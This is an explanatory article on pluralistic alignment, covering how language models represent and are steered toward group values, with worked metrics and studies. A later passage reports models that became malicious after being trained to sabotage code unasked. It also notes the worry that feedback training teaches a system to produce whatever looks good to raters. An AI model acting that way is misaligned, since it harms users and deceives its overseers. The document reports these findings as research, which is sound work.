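# Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism as tests of value representation in language models

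## Three kinds of pluralism in language models

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the part of this research that deals with disagreement between people. Developers of large language models, the systems that produce text in products such as ChatGPT, usually collect ratings of the model's replies from many people and train the model towards replies that score well overall. This works when the raters want roughly the same thing. On contested moral and political questions they do not, and pooling their ratings treats real differences of opinion as measurement noise.

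*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for the field, sets out three ways a model could do justice to such differences. *Overton pluralism* means a response covers all the reasonable answers to a question. *Steerable pluralism* means a model answers faithfully from a perspective, value or group named in the request. *Distributional pluralism* means a model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. All three are properties of what a model writes, so they leave open whether the model also holds organised information about what people care about, or only stereotypes and stored survey results.

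### One question, three tests

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical local dispute over whether a city should expand car-free streets. Half the residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

To test for Overton pluralism, a tester reads one reply and checks whether it includes all three positions. The percentages do not matter here, so the reply must include the 20% position as well as the 50% one. To test for steerable pluralism, the tester adds a condition to the request, such as Wu and Bodhwani's example of prioritizing access for people with limited mobility, and checks whether the reply follows it coherently. Such a reply could leave out broad expansion altogether and still pass. To test for distributional pluralism,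 the tester asks the question many times, or reads off the probability that the model gives to each option, and compares the resulting shares with 50/30/20.

The same behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model that always writes an essay covering all three positions does well on the Overton test, but it gives the distributional test no choices to count. If the model instead picks one position each time, in proportions that match the target population, it passes the distributional test but never writes an Overton-pluralistic reply. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions, and they recommend different definitions for different uses.

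### The Overton window

The formal definitions start from a question x and its possible answers y. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The Overton window is the set of reasonable answers:

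W(x) = { y : y is a reasonable answer to x }

The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A response or set of responses is Overton-pluralistic if it contains everything in W(x). A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output M(x) equals W(x).

The definition counts an answer as reasonable if evidence supports it or if enough people believe it. Taken literally, this would include a claim that a quarter of the population believes despite strong evidence against it. Sorensen and colleagues allow extra top-down restrictions, for safety for example, which would let a developer exclude such a claim, but the developer would then be deciding part of what counts as reasonable.

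The equals sign matters too, because M(x) = W(x) fails if the reply leaves something out and also if it adds something that does not belong. Wu and Bodhwani separate the two failures. Write H for the set of positions that people support and R for the set of positions in the reply:

coverage = (positions in both H and R) / (positions in H)

validity = (positions in both H and R) / (positions in R)

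A reply on car-free streets might present broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and a national ban on private cars, the last of which no resident in the example supports. Its coverage and validity would both be 2/3. A reply matches the window only when both figures are 1. Testing coverage alone would reward a model for padding its replies with every position it could generate. The best-known measure of this kind, from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is a coverage score, the share of viewpoints whose holders feel that the reply represents them.

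Sorensen and colleagues concede that someone has to decide which answers belong in the Overton window, and that this is difficult. A researcher could survey a population, group similar answers and set a minimum level of support for inclusion, or could ask expert annotators, which is hard to do for many questions. Choosing the answers badly leads to false balance, where a fringe claim appears beside a well-supported one as if they were equally credible. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but add that models at the time did this poorly.

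Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, extend the objection by asking for whom an answer is supposed to be reasonable. This affects the measurement itself, since two researchers who draw the Overton window differently can give the same reply different scores. They also object to listing opinions at all. A clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate disagree about a hospital's policy partly because they have different duties and answer to different people, and a list of three anonymous opinions leaves that out. This second objection is mostly about what makes a reply useful.

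### Faithful answers from a perspective

Sorensen and colleagues define steerable pluralism relative to a set of attributes that a model should be able to reflect, such as a shared culture, a school of philosophy or politics, or a particular value. A response y to a question x *faithfully reflects* an attribute a if it is consistent with a or follows from it. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes if, given x and any a in the set, it produces a response that faithfully reflects a. A claim that a model is steerable is incomplete unless it specifies the attributes, because a model may be steerable across political parties but not across religions.

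"Consistent with" is a much weaker requirement than "follows from". Prioritising access for people with limited mobility is consistent with expanding car-free streets with exemptions, with keeping current access, and arguably with broad expansion if the city also improves its pavements and buses. Sorensen and colleagues therefore expect the standard of faithfulness to vary with the attribute. A given ethical framework may leave only one faithful answer to a dilemma, but members of a population such as Canadians disagree with each other, so no single answer is faithful to the group. Anyone testing whether a model can be steered towards Canadians has to specify whether it should give their most common answer, the range of their answers, or the share who give each answer.

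Researchers usually steer a model towards a group with a *persona prompt*, which tells it to answer as a member of a named group or as a person with a stated profile. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers and found three common formats. Some researchers assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some describe a third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and some write an interview in which the respondent has already stated their gender or race. The prompt can also identify the group through a plain description, a filled-in category or only a name such as Ms. Garcia. In the five models that Lutz and colleagues tested, the interview format and the use of names reduced stereotyped answers and brought survey answers closer to those of the real group. A poor result from one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks information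 about the group.

Sorensen and colleagues name two limits of steerable pluralism. First, someone must decide which attributes are acceptable, since few developers want a model that adopts a hate group's outlook on request. That decision can be criticized as arbitrary, just as the boundary of the Overton window can. Second, a broad label such as "Hispanic" or "conservative" may lead the model to replace a varied group of people with one typical voice, and researchers may need to look at combinations of attributes to notice this.

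### Matching a population

A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group of people G if, for a given question, its probability of giving each answer matches the share of people in G who give that answer. Sorensen and colleagues describe such a model as well calibrated to G. They have in mind uses such as trying out a survey before sending it to real respondents, or simulating a population. The property is undesirable for a customer-support line, where the operator wants the same answer every time.

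Whether a model has it depends partly on its training. A *base model* is trained only to predict text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the same instruction to two versions of one small model. The base version continues the text as if the instruction were the start of a document, while the other version answers it as a question. The second version is a *post-trained model*. Its developers trained the base model further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then, typically, on human rankings of its own replies, so that highly ranked replies became more probable.

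In theory, a base model should show some distributional pluralism. When a question comes up many times in the training text with different answers, the training objective pushes the model to give each answer in proportion to its frequency. The population represented is whoever wrote the text, which for most models means internet users. Post-training does not push the model to match these proportions, and Sorensen and colleagues, *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) all report losses of pluralism after it.

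To say how far a model is from a population, researchers need a distance between two sets of shares. One of the simplest is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two sets have no answer in common. Suppose a model's answers to the car-free streets question split 70/20/10 and the residents' answers split 50/30/20. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 percentage points, which sum to 40, and half of that gives a distance of 0.20. One can read this as the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the residents'.

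The distance between a model's answers and people's answers can be small even when the model omits an answer that some people give. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people answer 70/20/10 and a model answers 70/30/0. The distance is 0.10, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would give. Other studies use the Jensen–Shannon distance or the Wasserstein distance, which also takes account of how far apart two options lie on an ordered scale. Figures on these different measures are not comparable.

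The limits that Sorensen and colleagues concede here mostly concern the choice of G. It is unclear whose distribution a general product such as ChatGPT should match, and nobody has collected answer frequencies for many open-ended questions. Proportional matching also reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer first uses a window of reasonableness to remove some answers. Ratto and colleagues add that survey results reflect existing inequalities, so a model that copies them may look neutral while repeating old exclusions. This is a reason for care in deploying such a model, but researchers can still measure how well it reproduces the survey.

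### Three classes of benchmark

Sorensen and colleagues also classify benchmarks by how they handle multiple objectives. A *multi-objective* benchmark reports a model's score on each objective separately, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and ranks one model above another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Anyone who wants a full ranking has to choose and state a formula for combining the scores. A *trade-off steerable* benchmark tests whether a model can adapt to such formulas at the time of use. If f is a formula and M_f is the model steered towards it, the benchmark can add up f(M_f) over all the formulas, so a model that can adapt will score higher than one fixed at a single compromise. A *jury-pluralistic* benchmark measures or predicts how much each person in a set values a reply, then combines their scores with a welfare function. That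 function can be the plain average or the score of the least satisfied juror, and Sorensen and colleagues give a one-parameter family of functions that runs from the first to the second. Trade-off steerable and jury-pluralistic benchmarks both assume that values can be weighed against one another on a common scale, which many philosophers who call themselves value pluralists deny.

### The reference population

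Of the three kinds of pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues define only the distributional kind relative to a specified population, G. Their definition of a reasonable answer also refers to agreement in "the population", but doesn't specify which population. Wu and Bodhwani argue that every claim about pluralism must name a *reference population*, the people whose answers decide whether the model has succeeded. Without one, they argue, a statement such as "this model is Overton-pluralistic" has no definite meaning. For example, the window of reasonable views on gun ownership will differ between American and Japanese respondents, so a reply could cover the American window but not the Japanese one.

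Wu and Bodhwani distinguish references for a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. They use an invented example to show that a model can succeed at one level and fail at another. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model that swaps these two figures still matches the overall 50%, so its distance from the whole population is 0, but its distance from each group is 0.60.

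Dividing respondents into finer groups leaves fewer people behind each figure, so it does not solve the problem. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report the sampling frame, the number of people in each group, the uncertainty, and how they obtained the model's answers.

Of the 70 works Wu and Bodhwani surveyed, only 29 specify both a kind of pluralism and a reference population grounded in human data. Counting a work once for each combination of the two that it tests gives 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. All four Overton entries use a whole population as the reference. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work that tested coverage of the range of views by country or subgroup, though they caution that such work may exist outside their sample.

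### Movement and fidelity

The reference population matters most in tests of steering, where not every change in the expected direction is a success. In the car-free streets example, suppose that residents who cycle to work favour broad expansion more strongly than residents in general. Someone asks a model the question twice, once plainly and once with a persona prompt to answer as one of these cyclists. All the figures are invented.

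| Answer | All residents | Cyclists | Model, unprompted | Model, as a cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 50% | 80% | 70% | 95% |
| Expand with exemptions | 30% | 15% | 20% | 4% |
| Keep current access | 20% | 5% | 10% | 1% |

Without the persona prompt, the model's answers are at a distance of 0.20 from those of all residents and 0.10 from those of the cyclists, so they already resemble the cyclists' answers more than the city's. The prompt shifts a quarter of the model's answers towards the option that most cyclists prefer, but the distance from the cyclists increases from 0.10 to 0.15. One in five cyclists wants something other than broad expansion, compared with one in twenty of the model's answers under the prompt. A tester who checked only whether the answers changed, or only whether the most common answer was right, would still record a success.

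Wu and Bodhwani's measure of improvement catches this. It is the distance from the group before steering minus the distance after:

improvement = D(unprompted model, group) − D(steered model, group)

D can be any suitable distance. With total variation, the result is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. The negative sign means that the unprompted model described cyclists better than the prompted one. Wu and Bodhwani state this lesson in a heading, "Movement Is Not Fidelity".

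The measure needs to be read alongside the distances used to calculate it. Because the model started only 0.10 away from the cyclists, it could never have improved by more than 0.10. A group of delivery drivers who answer 10/20/70 would be 0.60 away from the unprompted model. If a persona prompt brings the model to 40/20/40, the improvement is 0.30, but the model is still 0.30 away from the drivers, twice its distance from the cyclists after steering moved it further from them. Sampling error also complicates the comparison. If the cyclists' figures came from 100 respondents, the standard error on the 80% alone would be four percentage points, so a change of −0.05 on one question would be weak evidence. A tester would want to see the same pattern over many questions.

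Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking that the improvement survives a rewording of the prompt and that steering does not damage unrelated abilities. They want testers to include questions on which the groups hardly differ, to detect models that produce a sharp contrast between cyclists and drivers where there is almost none.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The improvement measure requires a group with recorded answers, but many steering conditions, such as "benevolence", are not groups that can be surveyed. Wu and Bodhwani note that, for a value or a role, a tester needs other evidence of what a faithful answer would be. One candidate is a psychological theory of how values relate to one another, which many researchers use both to label data and to check models.

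The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and that people rank by importance. Schwartz (2022) identifies ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. In that order they form a circle, with universalism next to self-direction, and tradition and conformity share a wedge. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, so one act can serve both, but an act in pursuit of one value tends to work against the values opposite it. More broadly, openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

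The evidence comes from questionnaires. In one common version, respondents read 21 short portraits of people, such as someone who thinks it important to listen to those who are different, and rate how similar each person is to themselves. Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating so that the scores reflect priorities rather than a general habit of agreeing. The theory predicts that the closer two values lie on the circle, the more positive, or less negative, their correlation will be. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values* (2022), which used a newer questionnaire with 19 narrower values in 49 cultural groups, found that the values fell in the predicted order around the circle.

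This lets a tester check a steered model without a survey of the condition itself. The answers of a model steered towards power follow the pattern that the theory describes in people if the model also gives more weight to achievement and less to universalism, but not if only the answers that mention power change.

The structure of Schwartz's value circle varies more between countries than the diagram suggests. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, analysed ten surveys covering 104 countries. They found the two expected oppositions, but openness to change also correlated negatively with self-transcendence, its neighbour on the circle, as did conservation with its neighbour, self-enhancement. In most countries the main divide ran between values that concern other people (self-transcendence and conservation) and values that concern oneself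 (openness and self-enhancement). Schwartz's other divide, between values of growth and values of self-protection, was pronounced only in more economically developed countries, and elsewhere the circle looked more like an ellipse. A model that reproduces the textbook circle may therefore match people in rich countries better than people in poor ones, so a tester who uses the circle as a standard is also choosing a reference population.

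## What a steered answer can show about how values are represented

When a model gives convincing answers as a cyclist, or as someone who puts tradition first, it is tempting to conclude that it holds information about what such people care about. The argument runs as follows:

1. When asked to answer as a member of a group, the model gives the answers that the group would give.
2. It also does this on questions that it did not meet in training.
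3. Therefore the model holds a usable representation of the group's values.

*Value representation* means information inside a model about what people care about, organised so that the model can use it in new cases. A spreadsheet of poll results contains such information but doesn't qualify, because it can't help with a question the poll left out. A tester can observe steps 1 and 2 but has to infer step 3, and that inference is only as strong as the case against other explanations of the same answers.

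| Explanation | What the model holds | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered survey results | Published percentages for each group | Accuracy falls on questions that no survey had asked before training |
| General obedience to instructions | Nothing about the group beyond the wording of the prompt | Answers change only where a question echoes the prompt, and answers about related values stay the same |
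| Stereotypes | One typical voice for each group | Answers vary too little within a group, and groups that really agree come out different |
| Separate stores | A full set of tendencies for each group | The model fails on combined identities, and what it learns about one group does not carry over to others |
| Shared considerations, weighted by group | One set of considerations, plus weights for each group | Answers that depend on the same consideration change together, in every group |

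Step 3 would be true if the steered answer came from separate stores or from shared considerations, which differ only in how the model organises its information. It would be false if the answer came from remembered results or obedience. Stereotypes are a borderline case, because a crude picture of a group still contains some information about its values.

### Matching the group

Step 1 requires comparing the model's answers with the group's own, because a model can match the wider population without matching the group. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of the two reversed groups, any model whose two figures add up to 100% matches the population exactly, even if it ignores the group altogether.

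| Model | First group says yes | Second group says yes | Distance from the population | Distance from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the group | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Reverses the groups | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.60 |

The errors cancel exactly only because the groups are equal in size. If the groups made up 60% and 40% of the population, 56% of people would say yes, but the reversed model would give 44%, and the error would show up as a distance of 0.12.

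The reversed model's answers are further from both groups' answers than those of the model that ignores the groups, but they differ between the groups as sharply as the accurate model's do. The reversed model may well have the right information attached to the wrong labels. So a bad steering score doesn't show that a model lacks the information, and even a good score doesn't show how the model organises it.

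The choice of groups also matters, because if they all give much the same answers, a model can match every one of them without telling them apart. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) screened its personas for this reason. It ran one model through the same 500 tasks with fifteen persona prompts and once with none, then chose six personas that measurably shifted the model's preferences away from its default and were spread out from one another.

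### New questions and remembered answers

Polling organisations publish their results online, often broken down by age, party and religion, and those pages can end up in training data. A model that has memorised them could answer as a Canadian or a pensioner without any more general representation of that group's values. Step 2 is meant to exclude this possibility.

The cleanest test uses questions that people first answered after the model's training data ends. If that isn't possible, Wu and Bodhwani recommend excluding some questions, groups or combinations of attributes from any training on survey data, and checking for overlap between related surveys. This overlap is easy to miss. For example, a question about car-free streets may be new, but if an older survey asked the same people about parking charges, a model could do fairly well by reusing the old percentages.

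A persona's effect can also carry over to new questions without being accurate. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tests these separately. Some tests measure how predictably a persona changes a model's answers when the questions, the country or the prompt format changes, while others compare the model's answers with those of real respondents. A model that gave every cyclist extreme views, on every question and in every format, would do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

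### Obedience and stereotypes

Testing a steered model on new questions does not rule out that it is merely following the prompt. A prompt such as "You value tradition above everything else" already states the value, so the model only has to pick the option that sounds most traditional. This takes skill with language, but no information about who holds the value or what else they believe. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a single word in the prompt can affect the answer more than the condition the tester intended.

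A tester can make the test harder by naming the group without describing it, so that the information has to come from the model. It also helps to ask questions that involve tradition without mentioning it, and questions about neighbouring and opposite values on Schwartz's circle. An invented group is a useful control. If the model gives firm, distinctive answers as a member of that group, some of its distinctive answers for real groups may also be made up to satisfy the prompt.

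Stereotypes are harder to exclude because they generalise. Someone who knows only that farmers are conservative can often guess a farmer's view correctly, even on a question nobody has asked before. But a stereotype gives the same answer for every farmer, although farmers disagree with each other, and it produces a gap between farmers and teachers on questions where the two groups answer alike. A model with one set of answers for each label also has no principled way to choose between them for a farmer who is a trade-union organiser, and real people with both identities may resemble neither stereotype. The links between a respondent's answers can also help identify a stereotype, since it tends to make every opinion follow from the label.

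### A small model of shared considerations

The last explanation in the table is the most ambitious, and a small calculation shows what it would predict. Suppose that people judge an option by a few considerations. Each option has a score s on each consideration, each group g gives each consideration a weight w, and the group's verdict is the weighted sum:

V(g, option) = Σ w(g, k) × s(option, k), added up over the considerations k

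The group endorses the option if V is positive and rejects it if V is negative. Suppose there are two considerations, harm avoided and tradition. Expanding car-free streets scores 2 on harm avoided because it prevents injuries, and −1 on tradition because it changes how people have long used the town centre. Group A gives harm avoided a weight of 1 and tradition a weight of 0.5, while Group B gives them weights of 0.5 and 2.

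Group A: (1 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) = 1.5, so it endorses the option.

Group B: (0.5 × 2) + (2 × −1) = −1, so it rejects it.

The same weights give verdicts on options that neither group has considered.

| Option | Harm avoided | Tradition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand car-free streets | 2 | −1 | 1.5 (endorses) | −1 (rejects) |
| Revive an old horse race through the centre | −1 | 1 | −0.5 (rejects) | 1.5 (endorses) |
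| Replace a historic bridge that has become unsafe | 5 | −1 | 4.5 (endorses) | 0.5 (endorses) |

The new bridge is the most informative case. The weights predict that group B will accept a loss of tradition when the harm avoided is more than four times as large, whereas someone who had summed up B as "the traditional ones" would expect it to reject the bridge.

A store of past answers with only two entries, "A: yes" and "B: no", both about car-free streets, can't predict answers about horse races or bridges. An added rule could copy the answer from the most similar past case, but its predictions would then depend on what counts as similar. If the rule compares cases by how much harm they avoid and how much they disrupt tradition, it uses the considerations that the store left out.

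In this model, a single answer also reveals little about a group's weights. A's endorsement of car-free streets implies only that A gives harm avoided more than half the weight it gives tradition, and countless pairs of weights satisfy that. The verdicts also don't show that the two groups have different values. B could have the same weights as A but believe that car-free streets prevent no injuries (a score of 0) and break with tradition twice as badly as A thinks (a score of −2). Its verdict would still be (1 × 0) + (0.5 × −2) = −1. The groups would then disagree about the facts, and a tester would need to ask about those separately.

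Even a perfect fit does not determine what the considerations are. We could replace harm avoided and tradition with their sum and their difference. Car-free streets would then score 1 on the sum and 3 on the difference. If A weights these 0.75 and 0.25, and B weights them 1.25 and −0.75, the verdicts are still 1.5 and −1, and the new model will match the original on every other option too. Wu and Bodhwani point out more generally that when a preference model infers hidden components from people's choices, a component can predict choices well without corresponding to any stable value. They recommend checking that the components survive resampling of the data, that they predict answers to new questions, and that people agree with their labels.

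Using one pair of weights per group is also still a stereotype, because it gives every member of B the same verdict. To reproduce disagreement within B, the weights have to vary between members. If every member weights harm avoided at 0.5 and a fifth of them weight tradition below 1, only that fifth will endorse car-free streets. Those members should also be more willing than the rest of B to give up tradition for safety on other issues.

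### One structure or many

A model that passes all these tests for fifty groups might hold one set of considerations that it weighs differently for each group, or fifty separate value systems that share only the network they are stored in. Success with existing groups can't show which, because for any shared structure there are fifty separate rules that would give exactly the same answers.

A small experiment shows that steering a model to express a set of beliefs hardly requires the model to share them. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article is a list of propositions from a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000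 of these articles without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state after the fifth proposition. When Andreas set that internal state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

This network counts as steerable on a persona test. Yet its training data contained no reasons why an A-type author would believe one proposition and not another, and its output as a whole contradicts itself. Steering a model to many groups shows that it has breadth, but not that the groups' values have anything in common or that the model has found a set of human values underlying them.

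A more informative test would be to change something that the groups ought to share. Suppose a researcher trains a model to treat car-free streets as preventing no injuries, using only examples in which it answers as group A. If the model uses one score for harm avoided for both groups, A's verdict should fall from 1.5 to −0.5 and B's from −1 to −2, even though no training example mentioned B. If it keeps a separate score for each group, only A's verdict should change. The researcher would have to record strength of opinion, because B rejects the option either way.

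Answers for combined identities are weaker evidence of shared parts than they seem. Someone who belongs to both groups might have weights halfway between the two, 0.75 and 1.25, which give a verdict of 0.25 on car-free streets. But a model with two separate stores could average their verdicts, 1.5 and −1, and also get 0.25. The two methods always agree in a simple additive model like this one. Researchers can look for shared parts more directly by measuring a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

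### Natural abstractions

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, also gives a theoretical reason to expect shared considerations. It predicts that very different learning systems will converge on much the same concepts, and that people use these concepts too.

Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* distinguishes between containing values and being able to point to them. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict all their behaviour, so their values must be in it somewhere, but nobody could say where. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks trained only to predict their data often end up with a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that most details of a tree, such as the positions of its molecules,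 have no effect on anything far away because noise drowns them out. The concept "tree" summarises the few details that do, and any system that must predict the world with limited capacity benefits from storing them. Wentworth argues that human beings are a natural concept in the same sense, and that they have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. The essay gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will hold human values in some simple form.

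*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a later post by Wentworth, divides the hypothesis into three claims: most physical systems have a short summary that captures what matters far away, those summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and a wide variety of learning systems arrive at approximately the same ones. The post treats the hypothesis as mainly empirical and says the tools for testing it did not yet exist.

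Critics object that the mathematics behind the hypothesis describes how much information a system holds, not how the system encodes it. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original but is useless without the key. Wentworth accepts this criticism, which matters here because representing values requires usable information. Critics also note that the results depend on how one describes a system. The positions of two particles may share information that disappears when one describes the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. One can likewise replace harm avoided and tradition with their sum and difference. Different trained networks often learn similar features, but separate training runs of the same language model have also generalised differently.

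Wentworth has since narrowed the claim about values, and now defends the view that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. Whether values themselves are natural abstractions is an open question. In the small model above, this would give some reason to expect different systems to share considerations such as harm and tradition, but much less reason to expect them to agree on the weights. If groups of people weight the same considerations differently, a system that learned all the concepts perfectly would still not have found one set of human values.

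### Representing a value and being guided by it

Representing someone's values is also different from acting on them. *Alignment By Default* gives separate odds for the two. If a system ends up with a simple representation of human values, Wentworth puts the chance that further training on human feedback will make it pursue them at only 10–20%. The system might instead learn to produce whatever looks good to the people giving the feedback.

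Andreas argues that language models, when predicting text, sometimes infer roughly what its writer believes, wants and intends, and that this inference shapes what they write next. In this account, a model can use a value without having it. For example, in a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, well enough to predict film ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron's activation high or low made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The neuron represents an attitude that controls the text, but the attitude belongs to the imagined reviewer, so steering it doesn't show that the network itself likes or dislikes the product.

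In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish a simulator from the characters it produces. They argue that a character can appear to have preferences and goals, but the simulator has none of its own and is not committed to one character in advance. They compare it to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

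If this is right, a persona prompt such as "answer as a cyclist" leaves open many possible cyclists, and each new reply may come from a different one. That could produce realistic variety within a group. It also means that a tester who asks every question in a fresh conversation cannot tell whether any one simulated cyclist's answers are consistent.

Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about base models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to the assistants that companies release. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. If so, the values that guide an AI product are mostly the Assistant's, and these are separate from the views the model can express when it writes as a cyclist.

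Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from how training generalises. When researchers trained models to slip security flaws into code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This broader change did not occur when the training prompts asked for insecure code, even though the code was essentially the same. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what the code implies about its author. Sabotaging a program unasked suggests malice, but doing so on request suggests only a willingness to follow instructions. Likewise, an opinion that a model gives because a persona prompt asked for it is poor evidence about the Assistant's own values.

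The same research suggests that a trait a model represents can come to guide its behaviour. In an OpenAI model that had turned hostile in this way, researchers found an internal feature that controlled much of the bad behaviour and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The feature that had helped the model write villains now influenced how it behaved as an assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can read emotional content from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of post-trained models, and presents this as evidence for the persona selection model. The result supports the claim that post-training reuses existing representations, but it doesn't show which of them guide the finished assistant.

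Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. Post-training also creates some new representations, they note, and current methods may be better at finding the reused ones, which would bias the evidence towards their account. They also leave open whether the network has goals of its own that no character accounts for. Shanahan and colleagues reject that possibility, and add that the distinction matters less in practice once a model can send emails or use other tools, because a character's goals then have real effects whether or not anything sincerely holds them.

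## Tests built on situations labelled with values

Answering as a member of a group depends on identifying what the group cares about and how those concerns apply to the question. Researchers can test the second ability on its own. They label descriptions of situations with the relevant values, then check whether a model correctly classifies a given value as supporting or opposing what is described. In later tests, they also instruct a model to prioritise a named value and measure how its answers change.

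### ValuePrism and Kaleido

Several later studies build on ValuePrism, an early dataset of this kind introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started from 1.3 million short descriptions that people had typed into Delphi, an online demonstration of a system that judged the morality of actions. They removed malformed and irrelevant entries, cut toxic and sexual ones to 5% of the total, and kept about 31,000 situations.

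People wrote the situations, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, labelled them. For each situation, it listed the relevant values (goods or ideals such as honesty), rights (claims people have on others) and duties (obligations to others). It also marked whether each supported the action, opposed it or could do either, and gave a reason. This produced 218,000 labels, about seven per situation.

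Three crowdworkers then reviewed each item in a tenth of the dataset. All three approved 91% of the values, rights and duties, and 87% of the judgements about support or opposition. When invited to add anything GPT-4 had missed, they did so only 0.35% of the time. In a separate check, 613 Americans, recruited with an emphasis on marginalised groups, said whether they agreed with 683 of the labels, and their answers did not differ significantly between demographic groups. These checks are better evidence that the labels are plausible than that they are complete. Approving a sensible list is much easier than noticing what it lacks, and a survey of Americans can't show what people elsewhere would have added. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the labels may favour the values of majority groups.

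They used the dataset to train a smaller model, Kaleido, to suggest values, rights and duties for a situation, judge whether a given one is relevant, judge whether it supports or opposes the action, and explain why. In one of their examples, telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, the suggestions include honesty and the friend's well-being. Honesty is relevant, but economic well-being is not. Honesty opposes the lie, while the friend's well-being supports it. The explanation for honesty is that someone who values it may prefer to tell the truth even if it hurts.

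Sorensen and colleagues also combine the judgements into a verdict on the action:

V(action) = Σ relevance(v) × valence(v), added up over the values, rights and duties v

Valence is positive for support and negative for opposition. The verdict is the weighted sum from the previous section, with relevance as the weight. In an invented example, honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a valence of −1, and the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and a valence of +0.9. The verdict is −0.9 + 0.72 = −0.18, slightly against the lie. A user who doesn't want honesty to count can set its weight to zero, and the verdict becomes +0.72. The weights are the same for everybody unless someone changes them by hand, since Kaleido has information about how values bear on actions but not about who holds them.

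Kaleido's relevance scores are also the weakest part of the system. It was trained to treat the values GPT-4 had listed for a situation as relevant and values from other situations as irrelevant, so it learned to predict what GPT-4 would list. When 18 people judged the relevance of each of 700 items, the share who found an item relevant correlated only weakly with Kaleido's score (0.25 to 0.31, depending on the size of the model), which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation.

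Kaleido adapts to details. Health is not usually relevant to "Leticia kisses Marco", but if Marco is sick, it becomes relevant and counts against the kiss. In 2023, raters preferred the largest version's lists to GPT-4's in 58% of comparisons, and its judgements of support and opposition were about as accurate as GPT-4's. Those scores are now out of date because current models are far stronger than either system.

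### From labels to steering tests

A researcher can turn a labelled situation into a steering test by giving a model the situation and one of the values, then asking whether the value supports the action, opposes it or does neither. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, used ValuePrism this way to test whether models do better when they write out their reasoning first. They ran the same comparison on OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, where the model had to pick a group's most common answer.

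Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were trained by several methods. The simplest was fine-tuning on the correct answers alone. Two others added written reasoning to the training examples, one from ValuePrism's explanations and the other from GPT-4.1 Mini. The last was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own reasoning and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

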